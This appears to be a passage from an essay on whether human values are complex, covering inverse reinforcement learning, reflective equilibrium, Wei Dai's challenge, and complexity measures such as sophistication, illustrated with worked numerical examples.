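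A few obvious assumptions may not be enough to reveal a person's values. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife and making a sandwich rather than stabbing themselves in the stomach. The commenter argued that this single choice is good evidence that people aren't trying to do the opposite of what they want, and thought that a large set of such examples would exclude most harmful reward functions. Armstrong agreed that a few bits can exclude any particular degenerate pair, but expected others almost as bad to take its place. In his view, excluding them all would in effect mean writing the intended reward function by hand.

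Shah added that a plausible assumption can be wrong. Another commenter had proposed assuming that people achieve their goals much better than they would by acting at random. If human activity is unintentionally making a terrible future more likely, an AI that relied on this assumption might infer that people want that future.

We can treat what people say they want as evidence of their values only if we assume that people tend to be sincere and to know their own minds. This assumption is short and may be good, but it doesn't follow from their behaviour. Suppose the commuter says, "I really ought to walk when it rains." The policy already includes everything the commuter would say, and the indifferent planner reproduces those words as faithfully as it reproduces the bus journeys.

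Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her action is the same either way, but her program is different. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. If she wants to lose, it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. We could tell which she wants by reading the program, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. In a human brain, someone would first have to work out what each pattern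 of activity represents.

In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong suggested that the division into values and biases seems easy to us because humans have a built-in ability to interpret other minds. The intended pair takes few extra bits to specify given that ability, but many without it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this way of seeing people, the preference stance, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something to predict it. We take the preference stance to find out what people want so that we can help them get it.

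Many of these human judgements are available as data. An AI system can learn from human writing to predict how people would interpret each other's behaviour, and favouring simple explanations works well for prediction. But the data don't specify that the system should treat those interpretations as correct, so it needs a separate instruction to do so. That instruction might take very few bits. If so, K(V|H), the complexity of human values given a detailed record of people, could be small even if no simplicity rule would find V on its own.

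### Recent work on inferring rewards

Researchers since 2018 have mostly assumed a planner and studied how much an observer can then learn. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work on this problem in economics and machine learning. A common model assumes that people choose well apart from random variation, so better actions are more probable. Even then, more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter catches the bus on 90% of wet days and walks on the rest. A reward equal to the natural logarithm of each action's probability, −0.11 for the bus and −2.30 for walking, reproduces this behaviour exactly. This solution is always available and, like the greedy pair, copies the policy into the reward function.

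Part of the reason is that behaviour provides too few numbers to determine a reward function. With two states and two actions, the commuter's policy has two independent probabilities, but the reward function has four entries. Researchers often fill the gap by fixing the reward for one action in each state, for example by setting it to zero when a reader gives up on a serial novel. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed values are wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do in new conditions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that even unlimited data from a known planner determine the reward function only up to shaping. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, but only if the assumption about the planner is correct.

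How much an observer can learn depends heavily on that assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If we assume only that a person's average loss from wrong choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn at most which action is best for them. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers and someone who loves them may both end up watching nothing else.

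We can learn more if we assume that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βR), where R is the action's reward and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the sizes of the rewards, up to a fixed total. If someone eventually chooses thrillers three times as often as comedies, the difference in reward is ln 3 divided by β, which is about 1.1 if β is 1 and 0.11 if β is 10. The same viewing record therefore implies a strong or weak preference depending on how consistent we assume the person is.

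*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as another thing that behaviour only partly determines. For example, the commuter might love walking in the rain but believe that the path floods. In some cases, a safe assumption about values lets researchers work out beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win. In games, where each player's behaviour depends on the others', *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that would lead to approximately the same responses, rather than trying to recover the exact one.

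None of these results contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because each assumes something about the agent. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has still been done on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper for the claim that it is "not possible to infer preferences from our behavior alone". The theorem about compatible pairs supports that claim. The stronger claim, that the problem remains even with Occam's razor, still depends on the conjecture or on the fact that a pair and its reverse differ in complexity by only a few bits.

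### Which reward function is complex?

A person's behaviour is compatible with reward functions of almost any complexity. The zero reward function takes a few bits. One that rewards following the policy takes about as many bits as the policy. A reward function with a million random digits also fits if we combine it with the indifferent planner. So even with a perfect record of what people do, we can't tell whether K(V) is high until we decide which of these reward functions represents their values. Choosing the simplest reward function that fits would make everyone's values equally trivial, because the zero reward function always fits.

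The complexity-of-value thesis therefore has to be about the intended reward function. Conjecture 9 offers it limited support, because the conjecture concerns the planner and the reward function together. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that the planner could be complex and the reward function relatively simple. If the intended pair takes 75,000 bits and the biases take 70,000, the values might take only 5,000. Most of the evidence for the conjecture is about biases, such as the effect of people's social security numbers on the prices they will pay. To support the claim that values themselves are complex, Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work, including work by Yudkowsky and by Muehlhauser and Helm.

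Their evidence that people disagree about what counts as a bias is relevant to the reward function. One friend may think the commuter takes the bus when it rains because of weak will, while another may think the commuter sensibly dislikes getting wet. The reward function that the first friend attributes to the commuter ignores the weather, and the second friend's depends on it. The two reward functions can therefore differ in complexity even though the friends agree about everything the commuter does.

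## Which values count, and how exactly must they be described?

The two friends who disagree about the commuter could ask the commuter to think it over. Philosophers call the end point of such thinking reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgements and principles agree after the person has taken time to revise each in light of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents it as John Rawls's answer to the worry that people's existing beliefs contain irregularities and distortions. A person starts from judgements made in conditions suited to moral thinking, then looks for general principles that explain and extend them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either one.

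*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, a July 2011 post by the blogger Yvain, gives the example of Bob, who thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Bob says five years when asked separately about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. If he sees both answers together, he may well want to change at least one.

Changes like this can shorten the description of someone's values. Suppose Bob has a punishment in mind for each combination of 100 amounts of stolen money and ten kinds of thief. At five bits per punishment, a table of them takes 5,000 bits. If he decides that the kind of thief shouldn't matter, 500 bits are enough.

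### Wei Dai's challenge

In 2011, Wei Dai, a programmer and regular contributor to LessWrong, used this idea to question the complexity-of-value thesis. If our real values are the ones we would hold in reflective equilibrium, much of their apparent complexity may come from behaviour that we would discard after enough thought. The evolutionary argument explains why people's present drives are complicated, but not which of them would survive that reflection. Dai claimed only that people who believe their own values are simple might be right.

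The commenter cousin_it asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, or sympathy for other conscious humans. Dai thought it plausible. Dai regarded boredom as an emotion and a habit, but saw no clear reason to turn it into a preference, and suspected that people dislike the idea of an endlessly repetitive future because they want to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. Dai also objected to the word "discard". In Dai's view, a person has to construct a utility function from intuitions, and so needs a reason to include each value rather than a reason to leave it out.

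The number of values a person ends up with could depend on their default. They will probably keep many if they drop a value only when they find a reason to, but may keep few if they require a reason for each one. In reply, cousin_it pointed out that the result of unrestricted self-modification would depend heavily on whether a person began by strengthening or weakening their safeguards against simplification. Dai agreed and added that ordinary thinking could also lead people to different conclusions if they began with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions.

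If one person could reach several equilibria, K(V) has no single value until we say which one counts. A participant in another discussion worried that even a unique equilibrium might be so far from someone's present values that moving there would be "a very aggressive operation". K(V) would then be well defined, but it would measure the complexity of values the person might not recognise as their own.

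### What the replies establish

One commenter defended the thesis by arguing that very few possible goals have short descriptions that don't refer to particular things in the world, and that a creature would have such a goal only if its design put that goal in charge. The commenter said that human brains have accidental complexity everywhere, and compared expecting them to yield a simple goal to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner in a regular grid. Dai asked why all of that complexity should be relevant, since a person with Tourette's syndrome who curses at random isn't expressing a value. The commenter answered that simplicity is the hypothesis that needs strong evidence. Someone else asked why simplicity should be rare, given that much of mathematics is simple.

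The comparison with air can support either side. Recording the positions of about 10^27 molecules would take an enormous number of bits, but the temperature of the room summarises their motion in a single number. Values in reflective equilibrium are also a kind of summary of a brain. A simple summary would be surprising if reflection preserved a typical sample of the brain's contents, but Dai was asking whether it does.

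Another reply was that people would protect many of their values. People who love their families or want varied experiences don't want to lose those desires, so they would resist any revision that removed them. But one participant noted that people can protect false beliefs in the same way, and that is little reason to keep those beliefs. Another commenter thought that reflection mostly ranks desires instead of deleting them. This commenter approved of writing a novel more than of reading funny websites, but had no objection to the websites after a good day's writing. If so, reflection could even make the description of a person's values longer, because it keeps the old desires and adds priorities.

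The most detailed reply concerned utilitarianism, which many people would name as a simple theory of value. A precise version has to settle a long list of questions:

- whether two identical copies of a mind count twice;
- whether storing a bigger number in a program's memory makes its pleasure ten times more valuable;
- how much moral value a complex AI loses as someone gradually strips out its intelligence and memory;
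- whether to maximise total happiness, average happiness or something else;
- how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people.

The last question remains difficult. According to *On infinite ethics*, impossibility results show that some otherwise plausible principles must be abandoned, and proposals for ranking infinite outcomes often leave a great many choices undecided. The commenter who listed these problems thought that utilitarians had made little progress in 60 years towards a theory precise enough to program.

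Dai replied that until recently few utilitarians had any reason to be so precise. Dai also pointed out that even if every precise theory is complex, we don't know that human values are much more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure. A person with no intuitions about some question might be indifferent to the answer, in which case the program can use whichever answer is shortest.

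A theory can also require many choices but take few bits to specify once the options are defined. If a complete theory requires 20 choices with 16 options each, there are 2^80 possible theories, far too many to find the right one by guessing, but picking one takes only 80 bits. If precise utilitarianism is complex, most of its description length must come from the definitions, such as a test for whether a physical system is in pain.

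A more practical objection was that the true answer hardly matters while nobody knows it. If values are simple but we can't tell, our state of knowledge is still complicated, and that is what we would have to give an AI. Dai replied that the possibility of a simple answer affects which plan to choose. If the answer is certain to be complex, hard-coding it is hopeless, and a better plan looks to be something like Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what people would want after idealised reflection. If the answer may be simple, someone might find it within a few decades and write it directly into an AI.

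### What would settle the dispute?

Some people reach simple theories of value partly because they like simplicity. In *Did you make any update regarding the simplicity / complexity of value?*, one participant suggests that theoretical simplicity is a major reason for another's moral preferences. A commenter in Dai's thread doubts that people would still favour simplicity in this way once they realised that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts, not values.

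Whether arguments from simplicity apply to values depends on what moral claims are about. According to a comment on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, if value depends on what humans are like, it can be complex because humans are, without conflicting with Occam's razor. Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, fits more naturally with simple values.

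Arbital concedes that nobody can definitely establish the complexity-of-value thesis without first settling on a precise metaethics, meaning an account of what makes moral claims true, and gives reflective equilibrium as an example. But Dai's challenge starts from reflective equilibrium, so adopting it doesn't settle the question. We would also have to decide whether equilibrium determines what is valuable or is only evidence of it. A person who ends up endorsing a simple theory has simple values in the first case, but may be mistaken in the second.

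### Separating structure from noise

The random cursing raises a problem even for people who reject Dai's account of real values. A tic lengthens any full description of a person, although it isn't obviously part of what they value. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann had a measure that leaves such things out. In *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, a Web of Stories interview from October 1997, he defined a thing's effective complexity as the length of a very compact description of its regularities, rather than of the whole thing. Sophistication is a closely related measure from computer science.

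Grünwald and Vitányi explain how to make the idea exact by describing a string x in two parts. One part describes a set S that contains x. The other gives the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log₂ of the size of S. Together the two parts are a description of x, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂(size of S) + a fixed overhead.

If the two sides are equal apart from a constant, S is called optimal. Among the optimal sets, we choose one with the lowest K(S). That K(S) is the amount of structure in x, and the rest of the information in x is noise.

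For example, suppose a person waves whenever a friend passes, and describing this rule takes 100 bits given a list of a million situations. A tic reverses the person's behaviour in 10,000 randomly chosen situations from the list. There are about 2^81,000 ways to choose 10,000 situations from a million, so recording which ones the tic affected takes about 81,000 bits. The table compares three sets that contain the record of what the person did.

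| Set S | Bits to describe S | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible records | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 |
| Records that break the rule 10,000 times | 120 | 81,000 | 81,120 |
| This record alone | 81,120 | 0 | 81,120 |

The middle set gives the shortest total with the least structure. Its structure takes 120 bits, and only about 20 of those come from the tic, to state how often it occurs. Plain Kolmogorov complexity would score this person at about 81,000 bits, nearly all due to the tic.

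However, separating regular behaviour from random behaviour does not separate values from everything else. A tic that came exactly once a minute would count as structure, and so would a gambling addiction that followed a steady pattern, even if the gambler hated being addicted.

The method can also classify things that people care about as noise. Suppose someone's ranking of 1,000 pieces of music is an accident of what they heard as a teenager. If the ranking has no pattern, it takes about 8,530 bits to describe and is a typical member of the set of all rankings. That set has a very short description, so all 8,530 bits count as noise. This remains true if the person follows the ranking for decades, because "follows some fixed ranking" is also a short description, and we still need the 8,530 bits to specify which ranking. Under Gell-Mann's informal definition, such a stable taste might well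 count as a regularity.

The evolutionary argument most strongly supports a high K(V) if human values contain many accidents of history, but sophistication tends to count such accidents as noise. Defenders of the complexity-of-value thesis who replace K(V) with sophistication to exclude tics may therefore also exclude much of the complexity they wanted to defend.

In practice, how complex a person's values seem also depends on what the observer knows. Gell-Mann gave the example of the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which seem to need a great many rules. Physicists believe the levels follow from two simple theories, but the calculation was so long that nobody had finished it when Gell-Mann spoke. A person's moral judgements might likewise look like noise, or a long list of separate rules, to an observer who hasn't found the principle behind them.

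### One person's values or everyone's

"Human values" can mean one person's values, a combination of everyone's, or only what people have in common. To see how much the complexities of these can differ, suppose that each person's values are answers to the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Everyone gives the same answers to the first 900, and each person's answers to the last 100 are random. If the shared answers have no pattern either, the complexities are roughly as follows, ignoring small overheads.

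| What we describe | Bits |
|---|---|
| One person's answers | 1,000 |
| A second person's answers, given the first person's | 100 |
| The answers everyone shares | 900 |
| The majority's answer to every question | 1,000 |
| Every answer of eight billion people, person by person | About 800 billion |

A combination of everyone's values may therefore be as simple as one person's values or hundreds of millions of times more complex, depending on how we combine them. A majority vote discards nearly all the differences between people. A rule that lets everyone live by their own answers to the last 100 questions must include the full list of answers, unless it tells the machine to ask people for them, which would make it an indirect specification.

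In the 2010 exchange about grandchildren, one participant claimed that a shared environment makes human values easy to describe. The other replied that it shortens the description of a second person's values once we have stored the first person's, but doesn't shorten the first description. In the table, the second person's values take only 100 bits, but the first person's still take 1,000.

Nor does a low conditional complexity mean that two people agree. Grünwald and Vitányi define the information that two objects share as

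K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. For two people in the example, this is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,100 = 900 bits, one for each answer that everyone shares. The two people also agree on about 50 of the last 100 questions, but only by chance, so those answers add nothing to the total. But if the second person gave the opposite answer to every question, a short instruction to reverse the answers would turn one set into the other. The two people would share nearly 1,000 bits of information and agree about nothing.

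Reflection could change these figures too. Dai thought that Yudkowsky relied heavily on the psychological unity of humankind, and that people who start with different moral intuitions seem more likely to diverge than converge as they reflect. If so, the values everyone shares could be simple even if each person's values were complex.

### Exact and adequate descriptions

An exact description of someone's values may include details that nobody would miss. One commenter in Dai's thread noted that a person who values only a few things can still have very complex values, because the exchange rates between those things can take any number of digits to write down. The commenter was more interested in how complex a diagram of the values would be without the strengths of the connections.

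Arbital's truth condition allows inexact descriptions, since it requires only that an AI achieve enough of the possible value. Let A be the set of all goals that would lead an AI to do so. The relevant quantity is then

the minimum of K(g) over all goals g in A.

If exact human values V are in A, this minimum is at most K(V), and it may be far lower. Lowering the threshold for "enough" can only add goals to A, so it cannot raise the minimum.

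A goal in A doesn't have to resemble V, and might share almost no text with it. In the 2010 exchange, one participant treated an approximation of human values as a description about ten bits short of the full one, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely candidates. Such an approximation is close to the text of V, but if value is fragile, an AI with nearly all of that text might still achieve very little.

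The difference between V and A also weakens the counting argument, which concerns a single string. Nearly every member of a set can be incompressible even though a very short program prints one of them. For example, almost every million-bit string with at least 400,000 ones has a complexity close to a million bits. But the set also includes the string of a million ones, which a program of a few dozen bits can print.

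Dai and cousin_it discussed an AI with a modest task, making a cheeseburger without destroying the world or killing the neighbour's dog for meat. cousin_it thought such an AI seemed to need a lot of specific knowledge about humans. Dai suggested a goal that assigns negative value to anything consequential that crosses a geographical boundary, except a cheeseburger. This goal doesn't mention dogs or most of the other things people care about, but it still needs definitions of "consequential" and "cheeseburger", and it doesn't protect a dog inside the boundary.

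Dai argued that even if this goal fails, the space of utility functions simple enough to write by hand is enormous, so our failure to think of a good one is only weak evidence that none exists. This is a fair point about a minimum, because one good function would be enough. But even an enormous space might not contain one, and Arbital's condition also requires that people could reliably identify it. A short goal in A might look no different from many short goals that lead to disaster, and K(g) doesn't include the work of telling them apart.

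Dai also thought that a goal for the whole future might be simpler than the goal of doing one errand safely. An AI that fetches a cheeseburger has to leave the rest of the world as it is, and specifying that may take more information than specifying what a person would ultimately want.
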